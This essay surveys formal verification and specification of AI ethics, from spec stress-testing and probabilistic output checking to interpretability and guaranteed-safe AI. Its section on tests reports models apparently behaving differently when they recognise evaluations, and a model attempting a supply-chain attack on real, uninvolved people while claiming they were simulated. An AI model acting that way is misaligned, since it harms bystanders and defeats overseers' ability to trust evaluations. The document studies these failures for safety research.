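Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow its Model Spec. A model can fail such a test because its training did not work, or because the spec requires something impossible. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for the second kind of failure.

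The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forces a trade-off between the two values, along with versions in which the user leans towards one of them. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. This produced over 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected a varied set of about 300,000.

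Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the scenarios. Another model scored how far each response favoured each value, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly in favour). The researchers measured disagreement by the spread of these scores. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

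Disagreement between companies could simply reflect different aims, so a comparison among five OpenAI models that shared one specification is more informative. Three models from different companies judged whether each answer complied with the specification. An answer failed if the majority called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five models pass | All five models fail |
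|---|---|---|
| the full set | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| those with high disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| those with high disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five models give very different answers and all fail, there may be no answer that would pass. When Zhang and colleagues read such cases, they found contradictions in the specification. One principle was to assume that users have good intentions, and another was to avoid helping with harm. If someone asks for information with both research and dangerous uses, a refusal breaks the first principle and an answer may break the second.

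The judges also disagreed with each other. Each pair agreed on roughly 70% of answers, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. One judge passed the answer because everything in it was true, while another failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. Both are defensible readings of a requirement to be factual.

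These percentages do not measure how often the document fails in everyday use, because the researchers built the scenarios to be hard. All five models might also share a fault from training, in which case their failure would not be evidence of a flaw in the specification. OpenAI has revised the document since then. The method can still find passages that a human editor should review. It takes few resources, and a laboratory can repeat it with each new version.

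### What a formal check could add, and what precision costs

Stress-testing finds suspicious cases, but someone then has to read them and decide whether the problem lies in the document. A conflict checker would prove whether the rules conflict, at least for the rules it can represent. It would also identify which rules conflict and cover situations that nobody thought to generate. Because it checks only the rules, it would work even though the model is opaque.

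The best candidates for formal specification are the parts of these documents that already look like SLEEC rules, such as fixed prohibitions and instructions about when an agent must ask permission. Suppose a company tells its agent to get the user's confirmation before every purchase, and also to place regular orders by a set time. A checker would find that the two rules conflict if the user is asleep when an order is due. The company could then add an exception to the plain-language document and train the model on the revised text, so the model would not need to read the formal version.

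Words like "harm" are much harder to translate. If a company defines harm as physical injury, a rule against it won't cover blackmail, but if the definition is leaving anyone worse off, the model can't help an employer reject a job applicant. The robot's fall rule shows that even a well-meant definition can go wrong. Its designers began with autonomy, replaced it with assent, and then reduced assent to a yes-or-no reading. That reading was "no" both for a person who refused help and for one who was unconscious. Anyone who understood why autonomy matters would have called an ambulance for the unconscious person.

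Laboratories can write specifications in ordinary language because their models interpret vague words much as people do, and often sensibly. But two careful readers may interpret the same word differently, as the judges did with "factual". Formal rules prevent this disagreement because their writers fix the meaning of each word in advance, though they sometimes choose the wrong meaning.

Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, write ethical rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement such as "the risk is high" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. They then check the rules for contradictions, redundancy, circularity and gaps. Fuzzy rules avoid a sharp line between safe and harmful, but someone still has to decide how true "the risk is high" is at each level of danger.

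Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. They also know of no agreed way to tell when a rulebook has enough exceptions.

### Planning when ethical theories disagree

Once a checker has found a conflict between values, someone has to decide which value gives way. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to build that decision into the agent. It starts from a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The paper replaces the reward with several moral theories. Each theory evaluates outcomes in its own way, and stakeholders rank the theories, with ties allowed.

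To compare plans, the agent uses *hypothetical retrospection*, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. It evaluates the decision in hindsight from each possible outcome and checks for grounds for regret. There are grounds if another action could have avoided violating a theory and was less likely to violate it. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it chooses the drug and the research fails, there are no grounds for regret, because the gamble was reasonable at the time. Choosing the beauty product can give grounds for regret, because the company never tried to save those lives. When every option carries some chance of regret, the agent picks the one with the smallest chance.

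Their main case is about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. He can wait two hours for a delivery, with a 60% chance of dying in each hour, or take insulin from his neighbour Carla's house without permission. If he takes it, there is a 60% chance that both live, 15% that only Hal dies, 15% that only Carla dies, and 10% that both die.

A utilitarian theory that values each death at −10 gives theft an expected value of

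0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5.

If Hal waits, he survives both hours with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the expected value is 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4. Theft is therefore the better choice under the utilitarian theory. Under a theory with a duty not to steal, waiting is better whatever the odds. If stakeholders rank one theory above the other, the higher-ranked theory determines the choice. If they rank them equally, waiting seems to be the better choice under the definitions, because theft violates the duty in every outcome, whereas waiting leaves grounds for regret only in the 84% of cases where Hal dies.

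Many people would find that answer hard to accept, since the agent accepts a man's probable death to avoid a certain theft. The procedure considers how likely each violation is, but when theories are ranked equally, it does not weigh a stolen vial against a life. So a method for settling disagreements between ethical theories contains ethical assumptions of its own, and it needs the same scenario checks as the smart home did.

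### Whether specifications exist at all

Mike Dodds of the verification company Galois raises a more basic objection in *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025). He argues that for most systems, nobody can write a precise and coherent specification. In his example, aliens threaten to destroy humanity unless it delivers a formally verified compiler. People know how to build one, though it would be extremely expensive. If the aliens asked for a verified web browser instead, humanity couldn't deliver it, because nobody could state exactly what a web browser is supposed to do.

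Dodds's real example is the PDF format, which was hard to specify even though it has a well-maintained standard and runs on a billion devices. Many PDF files break the standard, and every PDF reader repairs them in its own way so that users don't blame it for failing to open a document. Dodds and his colleagues could not say whether most files in a large collection were good or bad. After several years of work, their formal specification neither matched what real PDF readers do nor defined what they ought to do.

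According to Dodds, useful specifications tend to be mathematically simple and easy to reason about. They also tend to have a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings, attract broad agreement, and stay stable as the system changes. Ethical behaviour for a general-purpose assistant falls short on almost all of these criteria. People disagree about it, the assistant's tasks have no clear boundary, and OpenAI substantially reorganized its own account of such behaviour within a year. Dodds expects that AI may soon make proofs easy to produce, and thinks that specification will then be the obstacle: "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." AI may be able to help write specifications, but it could not settle a disagreement between the people who have to approve them.

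Specifications do not have to describe everything a system does, though. In *using formal methods*, a practitioner's guide, Wayne advises leaving out whatever is not of interest. Panchekha, a computer scientist, notes that engineers can often formalize lower-level requirements even when they cannot formalize the highest-level goal, such as making something attractive. He cites a project to verify the software that controls a neutron therapy machine, where engineers can specify what the machine must never do without defining health.

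Dodds accepts part of this. He describes a test case as a limited, partial specification, and recommends looking for other kinds that are as immediately useful and take as little effort. "Evacuate whenever there is a fire" is one example. Someone can write it without taking a position on the trolley problem, and checking the smart home against it would have exposed the fault.

The value of a partial specification depends on what it leaves out. A home robot has a short list of abilities, so a few dozen rules may cover most of the ways it can hurt someone. A frontier model's abilities don't fit on a short list, so it could obey every rule anyone has formalized and still cause harm that none of them covers.

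## Verifying the decision-maker when it is a neural network

Suppose a hospital replaces its delivery robot's short list of rules with a language model. The model reads messages from staff and a written description of what the cameras show, then picks from the same actions the rules did. The specification can still require that the robot never drive while it believes there is an obstacle, but the engineers can no longer check whether the robot meets it. The argument that model checking in machine ethics is a dead end for frontier AI is strongest here.

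### Why the old proofs do not transfer

In the original robot, "there is an obstacle" is an entry in a list. A model checker can set the entry to true, run the program and record the action, because the program stores information about obstacles nowhere else. The language model has no such entry. For each prompt, it uses billions of numbers set by training to compute many more, called activations, and some pattern in the activations presumably represents the obstacle. An engineer could train a probe, a small classifier that guesses from the activations whether the model believes an obstacle is present, and the probe might be right 99% of the time. But a proof about the robot's beliefs would then be a proof about what the probe detects, and the model might drive because of something the probe misses. Verifying the robot would also require showing that the belief the probe detects is the one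 that determines the action, which nobody can yet do for every input.

Frontier models are also harder to verify because they have no fixed list of tasks from which to derive properties. Copying a folder to an outside server can be a routine backup or data theft, so a rule about copying has to specify whose data it is, who asked for the copy, and what that person is entitled to do. Other tasks will depend on different facts, so a proof about backups won't cover them.

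A language model also has too many possible inputs for a checker to go through one by one. An agent with 20 yes-or-no beliefs has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 belief states, and a checker can examine them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A checker that had examined a trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁰ of them, and many real prompts are much longer.

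A system can sometimes be verified even if it has a huge number of possible inputs. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them, yet engineers can prove that it works for all of them. Because the circuit is regular, they can reason about how a carry passes from one digit to the next instead of trying individual sums. So the argument from input size depends on the argument from opacity. If someone found this kind of structure in a language model, it might be possible to verify the model's behavior on all 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts. Without it, a checker has to try prompts individually and can only get through a tiny fraction of them.

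### Five challenges from before language models

Researchers in formal methods, the field of mathematical specification and proof, recognized most of these problems early. By 2016 they had set out five challenges for verified AI. These challenges are illustrated by a car with automatic emergency braking, in which a neural network identifies what is in front of the car and a conventional controller applies the brakes.

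| Challenge | What makes it hard in the car |
|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Nobody knows in advance how many people and vehicles will be nearby or what they will do. If the model lets them do anything, a crash is always possible. |
| Writing the specification | Nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian to check the network against. |
| Modelling the learned part | The network may have 60 million parameters. The number of possible camera images has over four million digits. |
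| Computing the answer | Most tools answer yes or no, while the car's safety depends on probabilities and distances. For some systems of this kind, no algorithm can always find the answer. |
| Building it correctly from the start | Methods for training a network that provably meets a specification are in their infancy. |

To solve the specification problem, they proposed that engineers specify the behaviour of the whole car, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from everything, instead of defining a pedestrian. Engineers would then work out which of the network's mistakes matter. This is a good answer for a car, but it needs a requirement for the whole system that people accept, and some way to calculate how an error in one part affects it. A general assistant has no requirement comparable to a minimum distance.

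The problem has also become harder in other ways since then. The largest models now have trillions of parameters, over ten thousand times as many as the network in the car. They have to deal with email, other people's software, and users who word their requests to get round the rules. Writing specifications may have become easier in one way, because a language model can help draft them. Drechsler and Plump suggest that a model could translate policy documents into candidate formal properties, which ordinary tools would check for consistency and human experts would approve.

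The researchers also recommended pairing an error-prone component with a verified backup, but this leaves the learned component unverified. Others have kept trying to make exact claims about the model.

### Calculating what a model is likely to write

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and ordinary software then samples one. This makes the model a candidate for the kind of probabilistic model checking that Dennis, Fisher and Winfield used on their grid. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMchecker, a tool that does this using PCTL, a temporal logic that includes probabilities.

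The user supplies a prompt. Each text that could follow becomes a state, and the language model's probabilities set the chance of moving from one state to another. Because a formula can't refer to prose directly, a separate program gives each text a score, for instance by counting male and female terms. The checker then calculates how likely the model is to reach a text with a given score.

The full tree of texts would be far too large to explore, so LLMchecker prunes it. At each step it keeps the most likely tokens, stopping when their probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 80%, or when it has kept a maximum number, such as 15. It groups all the other tokens into one leftover state, which it does not explore further.

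Gross and colleagues tried this on open models with up to 7 billion parameters, looking two to ten tokens ahead.

| Opening words | Property | Model | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player won because | leans male within 5 tokens | Mistral-7B | 3.65% |
| The player won because | leans female within 5 tokens | Mistral-7B | 0.30% |
| Lolita, light of my life, | closely matches the novel after 5 tokens | Gemma-2B | 6% |
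| Lolita, light of my life, | closely matches the novel after 5 tokens | Gemma-7B | 33% |
| The exam was | clearly positive within 4 tokens | Gemma-7B | 10% |
| The exam was | clearly positive within 4 tokens | Llama-2-7B | 1% |
| Our story | stays above a readability threshold for 10 tokens | Gemma-2B | 1.58% |

The comparison between the two Gemma models is the most useful result, since it suggests that the larger one is more likely to reproduce a copyrighted text. Some of the interpretation is less well supported. Gross and colleagues describe Llama's sentences about the exam as predominantly negative, but they report a 0.3% chance of clearly negative text and a 1% chance of clearly positive text.

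The figures are exact only for the pruned tree. If each step keeps 80% of the probability, five steps keep 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the other 67% ends up in the leftover state. Mistral's 3.65% is therefore a minimum, and a result of zero would not show that the model can't produce the text being checked for. Pruning changed the result little in one short test. When the researchers looked two tokens ahead with Gemma-2B and raised the maximum from 9 tokens per step to 32,000, the number of states grew 19-fold, but the probability of male-leaning text rose only from 0.4% to 0.5%.

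Longer texts are much harder to check. The five-token check on Mistral had about 255,000 states. Encoding them took over six hours, and building and checking the model took almost seven more. Gemma's three most likely tokens cover about 90% of the probability on average, so one might keep only those three at each step. After 100 tokens, the tree would still contain about 5 × 10⁴⁷ texts, which together would cover less than 0.003% of the probability.

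Each result also applies to only one prompt. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with a near-synonym, the chance of male-leaning text changed considerably, and was much higher with "athlete" and "champ" than with "contestant" and "jock". An engineer who had verified one prompt would therefore have learned little about very similar ones.

BEAVER, a 2025 tool by Suresh and colleagues, also works on output probabilities. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) describes it as giving guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's output meets a constraint, such as using the right format, leaking no personal information, or, for generated code, having no security holes. Unlike a single figure from a pruned tree, bounds show how much uncertainty remains. If the texts explored so far that definitely comply account for 70% of the total probability, and those that definitely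 don't account for 5%, the true probability of compliance is between 70% and 95%, whatever the unexplored texts contain.

BEAVER's constraints must be *prefix-closed*, meaning that if a text satisfies a constraint, so does every beginning of that text. "Never reveal a phone number" qualifies because nothing the model writes later can undo the leak, so a checker can abandon a text as soon as a number appears. "Give both sides of the argument" doesn't qualify because an unfinished answer may violate it even if the complete answer satisfies it. Many of the tradition's "always" rules would fit this format, provided a program can recognize a violation in the text.

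Other tools sample conversations and estimate how often a model fails. If 300 randomly chosen conversations contain no failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. That figure is useful for ordinary users, but someone trying to make the model misbehave doesn't choose prompts at random. Moon and Varshney distinguish guarantees about the cases tested, about a stated distribution of inputs, and about all inputs, and they argue that no method that acts on the model itself can provide the last kind. This is too strong in principle, because researchers have proved input-output properties of small neural networks over whole ranges of inputs, but it seems correct for frontier models at present.

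### Putting the checker into the training process

LLMchecker and BEAVER examine a finished model, whereas Formal Raising, the October 2026 proposal by Drechsler and Plump, would apply ethical checks throughout a model's development. Drechsler and Plump were inspired by Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that engineers build a childlike machine and educate it. They also draw on "model raising", a recent proposal by Aydin and colleagues to include values in the training data from the first token, rather than adding them once the model has its abilities.

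The formal part is a list of ethical properties, each with a priority. In the demonstration program, protecting life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. The program sets aside the violations that two actions share and compares the most serious of those that remain, much as the unmanned aircraft's agent compared plans.

If an attacker asks where someone is, telling the truth endangers a life and lying does not, so the program ranks lying higher without anyone having to write an exception for attackers. If two actions tie at every level, the program reports that its ethics do not determine which to choose, and a human teacher can add a property or a training example.

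The program applies strict rules before priorities, and its only strict rule is against discrimination. Drechsler and Plump test this rule on a choice between discriminating and causing a minor inconvenience, and the result is sensible. They do not discuss what happens when the alternative is worse than discriminating. If one action discriminates and the other endangers a life, their code picks the one that endangers a life, even though life has the highest priority on the list. The smart home had the same problem, and the same kind of scenario check would expose it here.

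Drechsler and Plump outline several ways to connect the checker to a model. Developers could turn its verdicts into training examples, reward the model for satisfying the properties, or build lessons around cases where properties conflict. They could also let the checker remove bad actions before the model carries them out. Only this last option keeps the guarantee, by restricting what the model can do, and it proves nothing about the model itself. The others only influence training, where Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that keeping strict rules strict is a challenge.

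Like the aircraft's agent, the program relies on the labels it receives. In one example, an assistant uses misleading emotional pressure to steer a user towards a decision. The program rejects this action because the description already labels it as manipulative. Most of the difficulty is in recognizing manipulation in a real conversation, which a language model would probably have to do.

Formal Raising might still be worth trying as a way to produce consistent training data, with a record of why each example counts as good or bad. So far Drechsler and Plump have presented a short program and worked examples, but no experiment in which a model learns from them.

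### How much of a model researchers can read

The case against verifying the model would weaken if researchers could reliably find its beliefs, and some think they are closer to doing so than the field assumed. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but calls this a working hypothesis.

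Many researchers had given up on interpreting single neurons because some seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames much of this confusion on the design of early networks and on weak tools. In one early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of them did.

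*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also finds neurons easier to interpret than earlier work assumed, and tests how useful they are for safety. In open-weight models, selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. The neurons also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it. A developer who looked only at the model's answers could easily miss this.

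Even if Cammarata is right, a proof requires an exact description of what every part of the system does, including the parts nobody has explained. In a network with a million neurons, understanding 99% leaves 10,000 unexplained, and any of them might matter in a rare case. The explanations are also less exact than a line of code. "If there is an obstacle, stop" covers every case in which the agent believes there is an obstacle, while "responds to cat faces" summarizes only the pictures that people have looked at.

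Another approach translates a model's activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does this by training two copies of the model being studied. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information about the activation the description must contain. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

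This resembles reading a BDI agent's list of beliefs, but the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true or understandable descriptions. The researchers therefore confirmed their findings with other methods. An auditor can treat a description as evidence of what the model believes, but a proof would need the descriptions to be right every time.

Lindsey takes a similar view in Anthropic's December 2026 update. Translation into text is making progress and now underlies some of Anthropic's production monitors, but Lindsey's team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are still becoming more necessary. Lindsey notes that OpenAI, too, found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

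### Tests that the model recognizes

If developers cannot prove much about a frontier model, they have to rely more on tests, but tests are becoming less trustworthy. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they anticipated.

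Because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, Anthropic also looked for cases in which the suspicion affected what the model did. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how clearly the internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached the score that indicates such a connection, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. The model might have been more careful because it suspected a test, or it might have taken a risk because it assumed nobody would get hurt. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more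 common than the company believes.

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, which weakens a common reply to the verification tradition, that proof is impractical and testing is enough. But this doesn't make proof easier, and the probabilistic methods have the same weakness as testing. LLMchecker calculates what a model would write after a particular prompt. If the model takes the prompt for a test, the calculation describes how it behaves in tests. A BDI agent would not pose this problem, because "This is a test" would be one more yes-or-no belief, and the checker would try the program with and without it.

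An incident at UK AISI in July 2026 shows what investigators lose without such a list. During a cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

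Fisher, Dennis and Webster's rule for a satellite or an aircraft, that an agent should not intend an action it believes will lead to something bad, applies here unchanged. But to tell whether Mythos 5 broke the rule, an investigator has to know whether it believed the people were real when it attacked. In a BDI agent, the investigator could look up that belief. Järviniemi and colleagues had the model's reasoning during the task and its answers to their questions, and the two conflicted. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

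## World models and the guaranteed-safe AI proposal

It might be possible to verify the effects of a frontier model's actions even if nobody can verify its internals. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a family of designs based on this idea. The AI can remain a black box, but its outputs take effect only if a verifier uses a mathematical description of the world to show that their consequences are acceptable. The paper's seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Sanjit Seshia, one of the researchers who set out the five challenges for verified AI.

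Dalrymple and colleagues start from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT's underlying technology for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also behave well only because it detects that it is being tested, as evaluators now suspect of Claude Mythos 5.2. Dalrymple and colleagues would rather hold AI to the safety standard of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers had a better theory of why bridges stand up, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

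### The parts of a guarantee

By the paper's central definition, a guaranteed-safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together:

- The *world model* describes how the system's surroundings respond to its actions. It should cover every future effect that matters for safety and, where possible, err on the side of caution.
- The *safety specification* says which effects are acceptable. It should encode the risks that society is willing to take, ideally after collective deliberation.
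- The *verifier* shows how far the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. It may produce a proof, a limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that is sure to approach the right answer with enough computation.

An appendix puts this in symbols. The AI is a policy π, which takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. The world model is a function:

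m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

The world model m takes the current state of the world (S) and an action (A), and returns a set of probability distributions over what the system observes next (O) and which state follows. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy π and world model m a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier V computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies as guaranteed safe if V(π, m) lies in a permissible range.

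The world model returns a set of probability distributions because the people who build it may not know the exact odds. Suppose a hospital robot passes ten doorways on each trip, and its engineers know only that the chance of someone stepping out of any one door is between 1% and 2%. At full speed, the robot fails to stop in time in 5% of the cases where someone steps out. The chance of a trip without a collision is then between 99.0% and 99.5%. If the hospital requires 99.9%, the robot falls short. If it slows down near doors, so that it fails to stop in only 0.4% of cases, the range becomes 99.92% to 99.96%, and the robot meets the requirement wherever the true odds lie between 1% and 2%.

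Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people without any probabilities. The world model would list the ways a person might behave, and the verifier would check the specification against each one. They doubt that anyone could build an accurate and readable model of human behaviour, since such a model would itself amount to a general AI.

The world model may also be wrong. A footnote in the paper gives a simple case where the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε. If a policy provably meets the specification for n steps in the model, it does so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in ten thousand, this lower bound is about 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000.

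### How strong each part can be

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The three scales are separate, so a level 5 world model isn't equivalent to a level 5 verifier.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; assumptions are implicit in the training data | none | no quantitative guarantee |
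| 1 | trained black-box simulator | human judges' intuitions | improvised tests |
| 2 | learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people | natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | standard tests |
| 3 | causal models that human experts have fully audited | handwritten, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize | randomized tests built from templates |
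| 4 | models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | logic, with neural networks to recognize some human concepts | automated search for failures, using outputs only |
| 5 | none; the specification must hold in every possible world | parts written by AI, all audited by people | the same search, also using internal states |
| 6 | – | handwritten, for comprehensive properties | sampling that would eventually cover every input |
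| 7 | – | everything humans might want, in all contexts | levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | – | – | sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | – | – | level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. By this measure, the documents that AI laboratories publish are weak specifications. Claude's constitution would be at about level 2, because it is written in ordinary language and interpreted by a neural network.

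The specification also has to work when a capable system tries to satisfy it. Engineers often replace a vague concept such as harm with something they can measure. The measure may track harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once an AI optimizes for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The unmanned aircraft's agent chose among a few labelled routes and never searched for loopholes in its ranking. A frontier model can search much more widely, so a small gap in its specification may matter more.

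### A consequence engine with the same parts

The 2015 study of a robot that keeps "humans" out of a hole already had most of this structure.

| Part | The robot's proof | Guaranteed-safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| World model | a five-by-five grid on which each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole | everything the AI might affect that matters for safety |
| Specification | if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path, it never comes to believe the human has fallen in | an acceptable level of risk in the physical world |
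| Verifier | a model checker that explores every state, and PRISM for probabilities | any method that gives a strong enough guarantee |
| System under test | a small program with readable rules | any AI, however opaque |

The simulator inside the robot's consequence engine is a second world model. An error in the simulator can lead the robot to choose badly, while an error in the grid makes the proof misleading.

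On the scales above, the grid is roughly a level 3 world model, since people wrote all of it and can inspect it. The specification is also at level 3. The checker reaches level 9 because it covers every state of the grid. The parts of the proof that people have to supply are therefore weaker than the part that a computer does.

The team's other proof about the engine did not use the grid. It allowed each action to lead to any combination of outcomes, which amounts to level 5, the top of the scale for world models. This was possible only because the property concerned the engine's choice. An engine can pick the least harmful prediction in every possible world, even though no engine can keep people out of the hole in all of them.

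The guaranteed-safe proposal is also more quantitative than the tradition, but the difference is smaller than it looks, because the robot's researchers had already used PRISM to calculate the second human's chances. They did not say what chance would be acceptable. A guaranteed-safe design needs that threshold before the verifier can pass or fail anything.

### Outcomes instead of choices

Dennis and colleagues could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, so they settled for a property about the robot's beliefs. A guaranteed-safe design would not allow this substitution. If its specification required humans to stay out of the hole with 99% probability, the robot would fail to meet it, however sensible its choices were, because the second human probably had about a 28% chance of falling in.

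Dalrymple and colleagues consider a specification about beliefs, such as a rule that a chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful. They object that this would require a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs, which is difficult with a black box. This is the main reason the two approaches differ. Dennis and colleagues proved things about their agents' beliefs because they could read those beliefs but had no exact model of the world. Without access to the AI's beliefs, Dalrymple and colleagues need a model of the world instead.

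Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that the world may be easier to model than the AI. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, and someone who knows the rules can check whether a move is legal without understanding why the program chose it. But chess has a complete rulebook because people invented the game, and nobody has one for a hospital ward. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that whether the world or the AI is easier to model is an empirical question, and that the answer may differ by domain.

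A specification about outcomes also needs a definition of harm. An appendix to the paper proposes that an event causes harm if it brings about an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. This definition can handle the case of an employer who rejects a job applicant. If getting the job is worth 0.8 to the applicant and not getting it is worth 0.5, the rejection does harm when the default is 0.8 but not when it is 0.5, because then the applicant is no worse off than the default. Somebody has to make an ethical choice about the default in each context. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point.

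### Resemblance without influence

Their reference list, which is several pages long, contains nothing by Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Alan Winfield or Radu Calinescu. The closest work they cite is a 2019 paper by Andrea Censi and colleagues on "rulebooks" for self-driving cars, which rank rules so that the car can break a minor one to keep a major one, much as the unmanned aircraft's agent ranked its ethical concerns. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) had already listed 57 sources for a related research plan, including a survey of probabilistic model checking for autonomous systems but no work on verifying ethical choices.

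The resemblance is therefore better explained by shared sources than by influence. Both groups draw on model checking and temporal logic, which are much older than either group's work. Dalrymple and colleagues trace their three-part design back as far as the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961. A missing citation can't rule out indirect influence, but there is no sign that machine ethics shaped the proposal.

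The guaranteed-safe AI proposal might have benefited from research in machine ethics. One of its examples is a household robot whose specification includes the requirement that no harm comes to humans. The researchers who wrote SLEEC rules for a home-care robot needed far more detail, and their first rule about falls would still have left an unconscious person without help.

### Whether anyone can build the world model

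In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who later co-wrote the guaranteed-safe paper, published a more ambitious proposal, *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI*. They want proofs that extend to the physical level, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe the plan, engineers would begin with simple sensors, memory chips and processors that provably meet their specifications and reveal any tampering. They would then combine these into larger systems, verifying each one from its parts. In deployed systems, or at least in their key modules, ordinary verified software would replace neural networks. AI might write this software directly or extract it from what a network has learned.

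Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* rejects both proposals. Nora Ammann, another of the guaranteed-safe paper's authors, answers it point by point in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She quotes Dickson's example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but not that the craft would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the software. Dickson expects proofs about AI to have the same limit, because they will be about "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. A useful proof would also need detailed data about the world's initial state.

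Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model doesn't have to be exact. It only has to be a *sound overapproximation*, which means it must allow for everything that could really happen and may also allow for some things that couldn't. For example, a model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. For the same reason, it may not need precise starting data.

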